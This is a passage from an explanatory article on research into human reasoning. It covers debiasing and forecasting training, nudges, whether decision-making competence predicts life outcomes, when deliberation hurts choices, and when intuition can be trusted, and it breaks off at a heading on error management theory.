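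Korteling and colleagues play this result down, partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students who showed any transfer. It is the difference in how likely the two groups were to choose the worse answer. They also object, more convincingly, that confirmation bias covers how people search for, interpret and remember evidence, while the training and the case both centred on testing a hypothesis by looking for evidence against it. The students may have learned one useful technique and kept the general tendency. That would still be worth an hour of training, but it would be a smaller achievement than making them less biased. The groups were also set by the timetable rather than by random assignment, so they may have differed in other ways.

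Professionals can also learn from a short session. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 116 master's students and 56 of the analysts who assess a European country's risks of war, flood and pandemic, over half of all such analysts there. The session lasted about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture followed by the racing case, this time as a group exercise. Both groups then gave fewer biased answers, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones, and the analysts benefited as much as the students. The analysts had also been less biased than the students before the training, even outside their own subject, which the researchers had not expected.

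The participants took the second test the same day, and there was no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the gain. After the training, the students still gave biased answers to more than 45% of the questions and the analysts to more than 35%. The bias blind spot, the tendency of people to think they are less biased than others, shrank only slightly in both groups. Its size was unrelated to how biased people's answers were, both before and after the training.

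If the difficulty lies in recognising when a rule applies, long practice on varied cases should help. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, built a semester-long course on this idea. Students first met each rule in an easy case, where almost everyone accepts it. For instance, eating chocolate one day and getting acne the next does not prove that chocolate causes acne. Once they had accepted the rule, students met harder cases for the rest of the semester, mixed with cases for other rules. A student who forgot the rule when discussing capital punishment had to explain how that case differed from the chocolate one. The course also used rhymes, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses", for the fact that an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

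The researchers compared 113 of these students with 284 in other philosophy classes. They all rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly some facts supported a bad conclusion. For an argument based on sunk costs, the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4 over the semester, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. The trained students also improved on correlation and causation, regression to the mean, and opportunity costs (the value of the best alternative one gives up). They did not improve on the gambler's fallacy, which few students had committed at the start. Sixteen months later, on new questions, the effect sizes for the four rules on which they had improved were still between 0.83 and 1.06.

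These are some of the largest and longest-lasting effects in the field, but they should be discounted somewhat because students chose their own classes, only 28 trained students took the last test, and only one question tested each rule. Every test also had the same format, and one of the researchers taught the course, so students who recognised the format may have known which answer he wanted. The researchers checked whether the course had simply made students suspicious of every argument, and found that trained students were only slightly more sceptical than the others of two sound arguments.

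Some psychologists doubt that anyone can teach general reasoning. EducationHQ quotes John Sweller, an educational psychologist, who argues that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. The tie between statistical rules and the examples used to teach them fits this view, but the racing case and the improvement in analysts' answers to questions outside their field count against its strongest form. So far there is only a little evidence that training works across subjects.

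### Forecasting world events

The same intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament in 2011, in which volunteers estimated the probability of future events, such as a government falling by a given date. During the first two years, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training, which taught them to start with the base rate for similar events, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. They reported in 2014 that the trained forecasters were more accurate.

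The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training improved forecasting scores by between 6% and 11% over four years of the tournament. That is slightly less than the difference between a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time and one who says 83% and is right 83% of the time. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The first forecaster therefore averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, and the second averages 0.14.

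The gain is modest, but it appeared on real questions that people answered over many months, and few classroom trials have shown that. Forecasting is also unusually well suited to training. The volunteers learned to forecast and then did only that, on questions that always required a probability, so they could easily tell when to use what they had learned. They also found out later whether they had been right.

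### Whether training changes intuition

Training would take less effort to use if people didn't have to deliberate each time. In a 2021 study, Esther Boissin, Serge Caparos, Matthieu Raoelison and Wim De Neys tested whether it can work this way. They gave people problems like the one about the bat and the ball and asked for two answers to each. People had to give the first answer quickly while holding a pattern in memory, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then had as long as they liked for the second.

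After a short explanation of the solution, most people's first answer was right, so they had no error to catch and correct. The explanation had changed their intuition, and the effect lasted at least two months. A later study found much the same for base-rate problems. These results weaken the worry that avoiding errors must always be slow, but the tests used the same type of problem as the training, and it is unclear how well a trained intuition carries over to other types.

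### Changing the situation

A person who decides in a better-designed situation doesn't have to remember any rule. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of fuel economy. Most people think that replacing a car that does 34 miles per gallon with one that does 50 saves more fuel than replacing one that does 16 with one that does 20. Over 10,000 miles, the first change saves about 94 gallons and the second saves 125. If labels give gallons per 100 miles, people can compare the savings by subtraction. Other changes to a situation are nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others or changing prices much. University employees were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination when an email gave them an appointment they could cancel than when it gave them a link for making one. Nudges like this improve one decision at a time without changing how the person reasons.

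Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results in 2022 and found an average effect size of 0.43. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias and got 0.04, with an interval that included zero, though they allowed that some kinds of nudge may work. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided this bias by obtaining every trial, published or not, run by two American nudge units (teams that design and test nudges for government agencies). Across these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication. Even so, an extra 14 people in every thousand can easily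 justify the cost of rewording a letter.

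## Whether better reasoners do better in life

A person may learn to avoid errors on tests without benefiting in any other way. Scott Alexander thought this was roughly true of people who study reasoning seriously. In *Extreme Rationality*, the 2009 essay that introduced the term, he wrote that such study had given him clarity of mind but almost no practical benefits such as money, status, popularity or scientific discovery. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a business such as finance.

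A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities go together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one), with negative values when one falls as the other rises. If both follow a bell curve, a person in the top half for one has this chance of being in the top half for the other:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.1 the chance is 53%, and for r = 0.2 it is 56%. With no correlation it would be 50%.

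### Alexander's reasons

Alexander had little evidence to go on. A LessWrong reader had asked others to list the benefits they had gotten from extreme rationality. Only a handful answered, and most of their answers weren't very practical. Anna Salamon, who gave one of the few impressive lists, was surprised that people reported so few gains, since coincidence and the placebo effect alone should have produced some. Alexander also noted that the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who taught a system of clear thinking called general semantics in the first half of the 20th century, did not include an unusual number of geniuses.

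Alexander was puzzled that making better decisions could fail to make people more successful. His main explanation was akrasia, the failure to do what one has judged best, as when he wrote the essay after deciding that he ought to be studying. He thought willpower was usually the limiting factor, like the ingredient in a chemical reaction that runs out first, after which adding more of the others yields nothing extra.

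Weak willpower shrinks the gain from better reasoning without wiping it out, so the comparison with chemistry is probably too strict. Suppose someone makes the right decision 70% of the time and carries out half of their decisions, right or wrong. They then do the right thing 35% of the time. If better reasoning raises the 70% to 80%, they do the right thing 40% of the time. If more willpower instead raises the half to 60%, they do the right thing 42% of the time.

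Alexander also thought that most people are already rational enough for their own purposes. They may believe wild things about politics or religion, where a mistake does them little harm, but they are careful in business. His argument is most convincing for decisions that people make often and whose results they soon see. It is less convincing for choosing a career or buying a house, which people do only a few times, without finding out how the alternatives would have gone.

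Some skills don't depend on explicit reasoning. Differential equations describe how the balls move on a pool table, but nobody becomes a good player by studying calculus. Isaac Newton knew no formal theory of rationality, and Alexander doubted that Bayes' rule would have made Newton a better scientist. Success also depends on luck, height, social skills, intelligence and much else. A rationalist may notice that clothes matter and learn to dress well, but any sensible person could do the same.

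Alexander proposed that readers test this on themselves by counting their conscious decisions. For each one, they would note whether they had used extreme rationality in a way that had at least a one in three chance of changing the result, and whether they had then done what they decided. He tried this for a few days and found that he almost never used extreme rationality, and that when he did, he often didn't follow his conclusions. He admitted that the experiment was badly controlled, but it suggests that the correlation may be low because people rarely use the techniques.

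### The replies

In the comments on *Extreme Rationality*, Salamon replied that even intelligent, science-literate people make "predictably dumb decisions". They pursue a job for the money, sometimes through years of training, without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. They try to persuade others by explaining what they themselves want. They drive while tired but avoid swimming off Florida for fear of sharks. They decide they are "bad at" something and stop learning it.

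Another commenter replied that a reminder would do just as well. Salamon's list takes minutes to read and might well help more than the two rationalist blogs, which would take at least 256 times as long. A third preferred to learn the pattern behind the examples. The difficulty of transfer favours the reminder, because people with a list of specific mistakes at least know where to look, though the list can't help with mistakes that aren't on it.

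One reply to the comparison with pool was that good technique shouldn't require conscious calculation at the time, because a person can train their intuition beforehand and then rely on it. Experiments in which a short explanation changed people's first answers to the bat-and-ball problem support this, at least for problems of a familiar type.

One commenter questioned what success should mean, using the example of a world where the only way to get rich is the lottery. If 1,000 people have $100 each and half spend it all on a ticket, with one prize of $40,000, the ticket buyers end up with $80 on average and the others with $100, but the only rich person is a buyer. Alexander had remarked that many of the century's most successful people were notably irrational, which may be true but is little evidence about whether rationality helps on average. Another reader described rationality as the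 art of not failing. On this view, rationalists should do somewhat better than average because they don't join cults or buy every vitamin in the shop, but there is no reason to expect many of them to become billionaires.

Others thought it was too early to judge. In *Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great* (2009), the LessWrong member badger compared the existing techniques to school mathematics and pointed out that expertise in any subject takes about ten years. Yudkowsky held that the gains come only after further steps. Alexander said in 2018 that he still agreed with everything in his essay.

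### Measuring bad outcomes

Psychologists had already begun to study the question these bloggers were arguing about. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a study of 360 people in the Pittsburgh area, aged 18 to 88 and from a wide range of social backgrounds. Participants took a six-part test of decision-making competence that covered resistance to framing, resistance to sunk costs, accurate confidence, consistent judgments of risk, correct use of stated rules for choosing, and knowledge of what other people consider acceptable.

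The participants also filled in the Decision Outcomes Inventory, a list of 41 bad things that can follow from poor decisions, ranging from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. They reported which had happened to them in the past ten years. Most items came with a question about whether the person could have had the problem, so that people who had never flown got no credit for never missing a flight. A person's score depended on the share of possible bad outcomes they had avoided.

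*Adult Decision Making Competence*, a guide to the test from the UBC Sauder business school, reports a correlation of 0.29 between competence and avoiding bad outcomes. By the formula above, someone in the top half on the test had about a 59% chance of being in the top half for outcomes.

The same team later analyzed each outcome on the list separately in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). Of the 41 outcomes, 33 were less common among people who scored in the upper half. The other eight were more common among them, though the difference was statistically significant for only two, owing more than $5,000 on credit cards and getting lost while driving. Some items may not measure bad decisions. Divorce, for example, can be the best way out of a bad marriage. After the team controlled for age and social class, the outcomes most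 closely tied to lower competence were eviction, foreclosure, leaving a job within a week, suspension from school and five or more speeding tickets.

Age predicted the overall score more strongly than competence did, with younger people reporting more bad outcomes. Social class was a bigger complication, because poorer people tended to score lower on the competence test (a correlation of −0.52), face harder choices and have less money to repair a mistake. Controlling for class therefore weakened the link between competence and outcomes considerably, though it remained significant.

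These results fit the idea of rationality as the art of not failing. They don't measure great success, since every item on the list is a misfortune. They are also compatible with Alexander's guess of 0.1, because the study covered the whole range of ordinary competence, while Alexander was asking about going further from an already high level. Correlations shrink when the people compared are similar. If the relation in the Pittsburgh study were equally steep at every level, the correlation of 0.29 would fall to about 0.18 among people in the top half for competence and to about 0.12 among those in the top tenth. These lower figures are calculated, not measured, and a high scorer is not the same as someone who has studied reasoning.

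Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich asked a similar question about more traditional bias problems in *Real‐World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks* (2017). They gave adults from the general public five kinds of task, including probabilistic reasoning and questions with a tempting wrong answer, and measured three habits of mind: open-mindedness, concern for the future and avoidance of superstition. They found some links between these measures and everyday behaviour, which participants reported themselves, as in Pittsburgh.

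### Is it just intelligence?

People who do well on tests of bias also tend to do well on intelligence tests. In the Pittsburgh study, competence correlated 0.61 with a standard test of abstract reasoning and 0.50 with reading comprehension, but only 0.22 with how rationally people said they made decisions. If the tests of bias only measured intelligence, their link with life outcomes would not be a new finding.

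Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, argue that good decision-making involves more than cognitive ability. The link between decision-making scores and life outcomes remained after they controlled for two ability tests, social class and demographics. Older people do worse than younger people at applying complicated rules for choosing, which depends heavily on abstract reasoning, but they are better at ignoring sunk costs, perhaps because experience has taught them to worry less about losses. The skill is also fairly stable. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, scores at age 19 correlated with scores at age 30, even after controlling for cognitive ability.

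Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests miss an important part of rationality, because they measure how well people can think when told to but not how inclined they are to stop and think when an easy answer comes to mind. In 2016 he, West and Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a 20-part test. Its sections on probabilistic and statistical reasoning correlate at around 0.5 with cognitive ability, so what they measure overlaps a good deal with intelligence but is not the same thing.

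In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues tested whether the two are distinct, using ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality on 331 people. For each kind of test, they estimated a common factor, which removes much of the measurement error in any single test. The two factors correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variance (0.54²). A model that treated rationality and intelligence as one factor fitted the data clearly worse. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

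The factor these tests shared was rather narrow, however. It accounted for 74% of the variation in answers to conjunction problems like Linda's, 33% for one kind of base-rate problem, and only 11% for a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. On the fourth test, another kind of base-rate problem, people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the correct one. Burgoyne and colleagues left this test out of the factor. That was reasonable if they wanted a factor they could interpret, but it is awkward for the idea that rationality is one general ability.

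Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from two studies. They too found a single factor, but it explained only a modest part of the variation in people's answers. It correlated most strongly with numeracy and actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own views. Its links to life outcomes, including the Decision Outcomes Inventory, job satisfaction and other people's ratings of a person's decisions, were all weaker. Del Missier, Mäntylä and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Underpinnings of Decision-Making Competence*, review evidence that decision-making competence rests partly on memory.

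The tests of bias seem to measure something that intelligence tests miss, but much of it may be skill with numbers and a willingness to change one's mind. If rationality is several loosely related skills, no single correlation with success, whether 0.1 or 0.29, will apply to all of them. It would be more useful for someone choosing what to study to know which skills prevent which misfortunes, but there is still little evidence about this.

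### Why a correlation doesn't show that training would help

A third factor can produce a correlation between two things that have no effect on each other. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.3 with avoiding bad outcomes, and decision-making competence has no effect on them. Because competence correlates at 0.61 with intelligence, it would still correlate at about 0.18 (0.61 × 0.3) with avoiding bad outcomes. Researchers can control for intelligence statistically, but a single test measures it imperfectly, so some of its influence remains. The same problem arises with social class, which the Pittsburgh researchers inferred from the organisations that had put them in touch with each participant.

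Problems in life may also lower people's scores on reasoning tests. Someone who has just lost their home, for example, may be too worried to concentrate. Studies that follow people over time help show which came first. In one that Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe, children's decision-making competence at age 10 or 11 predicted their problems with other people two years later. But a stable trait such as intelligence, or a difficult home, could still cause both.

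Even if competence causes better outcomes, the gain from training might be small. In the meta-analysis of randomised trials, the average training programme reduced biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations. If training raised real competence by that much, and the whole correlation of 0.29 between competence and outcomes were causal, outcomes would improve by 0.26 × 0.29, or about 0.075 standard deviations. The gain could be smaller still, because an improvement on tests may not transfer to everyday decisions.

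### The workshop study

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that Salamon helped found in 2012, has come closer than most to testing extreme rationality itself. Its workshops last several days and teach planning and habit formation as well as techniques for better judgment, so they also address the lack of willpower that Alexander complained of. In a study published in 2015, the center asked participants the same questions before a workshop and about a year later. On average, they reported being more satisfied with their lives and more emotionally stable the second time.

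The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the workshops caused the change. People may be most likely to sign up when things are going badly, and would tend to feel better a year later anyway. Many participants were young adults, who often become more emotionally stable as they get older. Those who got nothing from the workshop may have been less likely to answer the second survey. Those who did answer had spent time and money on the workshop, which gave them a reason to believe it had worked. Even a real improvement might have come from the friends participants made there.

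A better design would accept applicants by lottery and survey both winners and losers. The study would have to be large. If half the participants receive training, a correlation of 0.1 between training and success corresponds to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups. A trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. To detect the difference of 0.075 standard deviations estimated above, it would need about 2,800 in each group.

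## When thinking longer leads to worse choices

In 1772 Benjamin Franklin advised a friend considering a job offer to list the reasons for and against in two columns, add to them for three or four days, and then see where the balance lay. Charles Darwin later did much the same to decide whether to marry, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. This kind of deliberation takes time, and some psychologists have argued that it can also lead people to choose worse or be less happy with what they choose.

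Forst and Glöckner's volunteers chose slightly better between the two stocks when they took their time, but they had all the information and could calculate the best answer. The evidence against deliberation comes from other tasks, where people judge their own tastes, rely on memory, look for the best of many options or use a physical skill.

### Giving reasons for a preference

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others explained why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who wrote about their studies correlated at 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared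 with 0.11 for those who analysed the jams.

The proposed explanation is that people often don't know exactly why they like something. When asked for reasons, they come up with ones that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, then change their opinion to match. For example, someone who likes a Monet painting of a haystack may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a boring subject, and so come to like the painting less.

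Wilson and Schooler also gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses. Some wrote down their reasons for wanting or not wanting to take each course, and others rated how much each piece of information mattered to them. Both groups made choices that agreed less with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. Rating the information worsened choices more than giving reasons did, according to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*. Wilson and Schooler thought the ratings made the courses seem more alike, because people who consider every detail tend to give trivial ones too much weight.

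Expert opinion is a doubtful standard for matters of taste, since a student who prefers the jam that experts ranked 24th has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and used people's later satisfaction instead. They let 43 women choose one of five posters to take home. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope. Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons had faded by then and the women's original tastes had returned.

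The difference in satisfaction has an effect size of about 0.7, but only 40 women answered the later questions, so the true effect may well be smaller.

Newell and Shanks also doubt that the jam study shows that thinking is harmful in general. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though this was too small a group to show much. Newer evidence also suggests that people know more about their own choices than Wilson assumed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues compared people's accounts of how they had chosen with the process that best explained their choices, and found across five studies that people were often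 highly accurate.

There seem to be no large replications of the jam study, but smaller experiments have found similar effects. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported that basketball fans predicted the winners of college tournament games less accurately after analysing their reasons, even though the result of a game doesn't depend on taste. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. This suggests that giving reasons hurts judgment when a person already has a good impression that is hard to put into words, and helps when the answer can be worked out from facts the person can state. Wilson and colleagues add that people who know a subject well are less likely to be misled, because the reasons they think of tend to fit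 their existing opinions.

### Deliberation without attention

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further and claimed that people make complex choices better without conscious thought. Conscious thought can hold only a few items at once, so someone comparing four cars on a dozen features will lose track of most of the features. He proposed that unconscious thought has no such limit and can weigh everything together while the person does something else.

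In a 2006 experiment published in *Science*, Dijksterhuis and colleagues showed people facts about four imaginary cars, one at a time. Some people then thought about the cars for a few minutes, while others solved anagrams. When there were many facts, 60% of the distracted people chose the car with the most good features, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. Random guessing would also give 25%. News reports advised people to sleep on big decisions.

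Each group had only 20 people, so the figures amount to 12 correct choices in one group and 5 in the other. Experiments this small, like many of the anchoring studies, tend to exaggerate any effect they find.

Later results were mixed. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (2008), Acker found little evidence of an advantage for unconscious thought across 17 experiments. In 2011, a meta-analysis by Dijksterhuis and other supporters of the theory reported a small advantage that was larger under some conditions, such as when the distraction was a word-search puzzle and each car's features appeared together.

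Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran an experiment that met all of these conditions with 399 students. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a word-search puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. In six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, the combined figures were 31% and 62%.

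Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their result was about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was the size those six experiments suggested. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should then be about 89% confident that there is no effect. In their meta-analysis of 61 results, including their own, 45 were not significant, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The average effect size was 0.15 in favour of distraction, but it fell to 0.018 after a correction for publication bias (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). A separate meta-analysis of medical decisions by Miguel Vadillo and colleagues, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), also found no significant benefit from distraction.

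The theory has failed, but these experiments don't show that deliberation is useful. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and those who had to wait three minutes said they had needed only 37 seconds. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think most had made up their minds while reading the facts. The students also had to deliberate from memory, whereas a person choosing a real car can make a table of the features. The limited capacity of conscious thought is therefore a reason to write things down, as Franklin did, rather than to distract oneself with a puzzle.

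The definition of the best car was also questionable, since it often counted cupholders as much as fuel economy. When Newell and other researchers asked people how much each feature mattered to them, they found that most had chosen the best car by their own ratings, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or chosen immediately.

### Looking for the best job

A person can also choose well and feel bad about it. Simon contrasted satisficing with maximising, which means looking for the best option. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) turned this contrast into a personality questionnaire, the Maximization Scale. In seven samples, people with higher scores tended to be less happy, less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to depression and regret.

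Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), tested whether maximisers at least get better results. They gave most of the maximisation scale to 548 final-year students at 11 colleges and universities, and followed them as they looked for work. They called the half with higher scores maximisers and the other half satisficers. The maximisers' average starting salary was $44,515, 20% more than the satisficers' $37,085. But the maximisers were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, rating their satisfaction at 7.02 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.58 for the satisficers, an effect size of about 0.34.

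The maximisers did not get more interviews or offers, and controlling for grades, subject and university rank did not remove the salary difference. Part of that difference was associated with their greater use of outside help, such as careers offices, company rankings, family advice and comparison with other students. Iyengar and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to the search itself, which they say raises expectations and gives people more rejected options to regret. Maximisers fantasised more about jobs they weren't pursuing and were more likely to wish they had pursued more options. Together, these two measures accounted for the link between maximising and lower satisfaction.

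This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wishing you had applied for more jobs is close to being dissatisfied, and the students answered both questions in the same survey. Maximisers were also already gloomier in the autumn, when they averaged 5.54 out of 9 for negative feelings about the job search, compared with 4.81 for satisficers. Iyengar and colleagues controlled for this and still found a link between regret and dissatisfaction. But the analyses of salary and satisfaction covered only about 120 students, who rated their jobs before starting them. Nobody assigned students to search more or less, so the study can't show that a maximiser who learned to settle for less would be happier.

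Researchers have also criticized the scale. One item is "When shopping, I have a hard time finding clothes that I really love", and a person could agree with it because they are hard to please, without looking for the best. *Are maximizers really unhappy*, by Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse (2008), introduced a new scale that focused on wanting the best, and scores on it were not related to dissatisfaction with life. Gergana Nenkov and colleagues found that the original scale measured three different things: high standards, searching through alternatives, and difficulty in deciding.

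Researchers later published nearly a dozen scales, with conflicting results. Nathan Cheek and Schwartz reviewed them in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (2016) and proposed separating the goal of making the best choice from the strategy of searching through many alternatives. The distinction matters for anyone who wants to choose more rationally, because high standards don't require an endless search. For example, the flat hunter who requires a flat worth at least 0.8 can stop as soon as one meets that standard.

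### Attending to one's own movements

Thinking too much during a physical action can make people perform it worse. Choking means performing worse than usual under pressure, despite wanting to do well. Zheng Cao, Joseph Price and Daniel Stone found in 2011 that professional basketball players' free-throw success rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than normal in the last seconds of very close games.

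Skilled players may do worse under pressure because they start to monitor their movements. Beginners control each step of a movement consciously, while practice turns the steps into a single routine that needs little attention. On this explanation, monitoring breaks the routine up into steps again. In 2002 Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues tested whether attention alone could hurt performance. Experienced golfers putted while listening for a particular tone, and also while attending to their swing and saying "stop" when it ended. They putted more accurately when listening for the tone.

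In a second experiment, football players dribbled a ball between cones while either listening for a word or attending to which side of their foot had touched the ball. Experienced players using their right foot did better when listening for the word. Beginners did better when attending to the foot, and so did experienced players using their weaker left foot. Attending to the foot therefore helped or harmed the same players depending on how well they had practised the movement.

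Pressure can also harm performance by leaving people too little attention rather than too much. In a 2005 study by Beilock and Carr, students with the best working memory did worse on difficult arithmetic problems when they were under pressure, probably because worry used up the capacity they normally relied on. Telling them to stop thinking about the arithmetic would not have helped. The basketball results fit either explanation.

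If monitoring is the problem, people who have never learned explicit rules for a movement should be less likely to choke. In 1992 Rich Masters taught beginners to putt, giving some of them instructions and making others call out random letters as they practised so that they could not work out rules. Under pressure in the final test, the instructed group stopped improving and the letter group kept improving. But the letter group no longer had to call out letters in that test, which may have made it easier for them. Lew Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in 1996 even when people had to keep calling out letters, but James Bright and Olivia Freedman did not find it in 1998.

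These experiments were small, and a larger body of research on a related idea has held up poorly. Many coaches believe that athletes perform better when they focus on the effect of a movement, such as the motion of the golf club, rather than on their own body. In 2024 Brad McKay and colleagues reanalysed the largest meta-analysis supporting this advice and corrected it for publication bias, which reduced the estimated effect on performance to 0.01, or almost zero. Many participants were not experts, so this doesn't refute the theory of choking, but it does mean the theory needs larger tests with skilled people.

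### When to trust intuition

An intuition is worth trusting only if the person has had a way to learn it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when this is so. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide quickly and well, and he expected to disagree with Kahneman. The two agreed on almost everything except how often intuition goes wrong.

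Both accepted Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition. Experienced nurses, for example, could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. They couldn't at first explain how, but detailed interviews revealed the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires two conditions:

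1. The situation must contain reliable cues to what is going on or what will happen.
2. The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through practice and good feedback.

Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions. Stock pickers don't meet the first, since a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century doctor was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, and checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he was infecting them himself because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

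Even good experts can have sound judgment in one part of their work but not another. Auditors, for instance, may judge ordinary accounts well and signs of fraud badly. How confident people feel doesn't help them tell the difference. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate.

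These conditions help explain the experiments on reasons and movement. People have eaten jam many times and know at once whether they enjoy it, so their first reaction is well trained, as is an experienced golfer's swing. People get little practice or feedback in choosing jobs, so their first impressions of a job are less trustworthy. This may be why the students who used more outside information found better-paid jobs.

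People who rely on good intuition may still deliberate. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one plan, but before acting they imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and went on to another if they couldn't fix it.

When the conditions are not met, thinking harder about each case may not help much. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl used about 20 studies to compare experts' predictions of outcomes such as college success and reoffending with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, though they used only part of the information the experts had. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas to imitate the individual judgments of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a clinician's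 judgment of the same case may vary from day to day and a formula's does not.

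## Whether natural selection favours biased minds

Practice with good feedback can produce useful intuitions, but it is a poor way to learn about dangers that kill on the first mistake. Some evolutionary psychologists think natural selection favoured certain biases in human judgment because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

### When the two possible mistakes have different costs

Suppose someone walking in a forest sees something long, dark and thin on the path. It is probably a stick but could be a snake. Let p be the probability that it is a snake. Stepping round a stick is a false alarm, which wastes a little effort and has a small cost, F. Treading on a snake is a miss, with a much larger cost, M. On average, stepping round the object costs (1 − p) × F and walking straight on costs p × M. Stepping round is therefore the better choice when

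(1 − p) × F < p × M

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The walker should step round anything that has more than a 1% chance of being a snake.

Suppose 50 of every 10,000 such objects are snakes, and that at a glance 90% of the snakes and 10% of the sticks look like snakes. Then 1,040 objects look like snakes and 45 of them are, so an object that looks like a snake has a 4.3% chance of being one, which is over the threshold. An object that looks like a stick has about a 0.06% chance of being a snake, which is well under it. The table compares three policies, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 99.

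| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never step round | 0 | 50 | 50 | 4,950 |
| Step round whatever looks like a snake | 995 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,490 |
| Step round everything | 9,950 | 0 | 9,950 | 9,950 |

The walker who follows the threshold rule makes 20 times as many errors as one who never steps round, but loses less than a third as much overall.

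The difference in harm doesn't have to be this large to matter. The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful, 20% when a miss is four times as harmful, and 1% when it is 99 times as harmful. Going from equal harm to a ratio of 4 lowers the threshold by 30 percentage points, while going from 4 to 99 lowers it by only 19. McKay and Efferson (2010) prove in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that this pattern holds generally.

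### Error management theory

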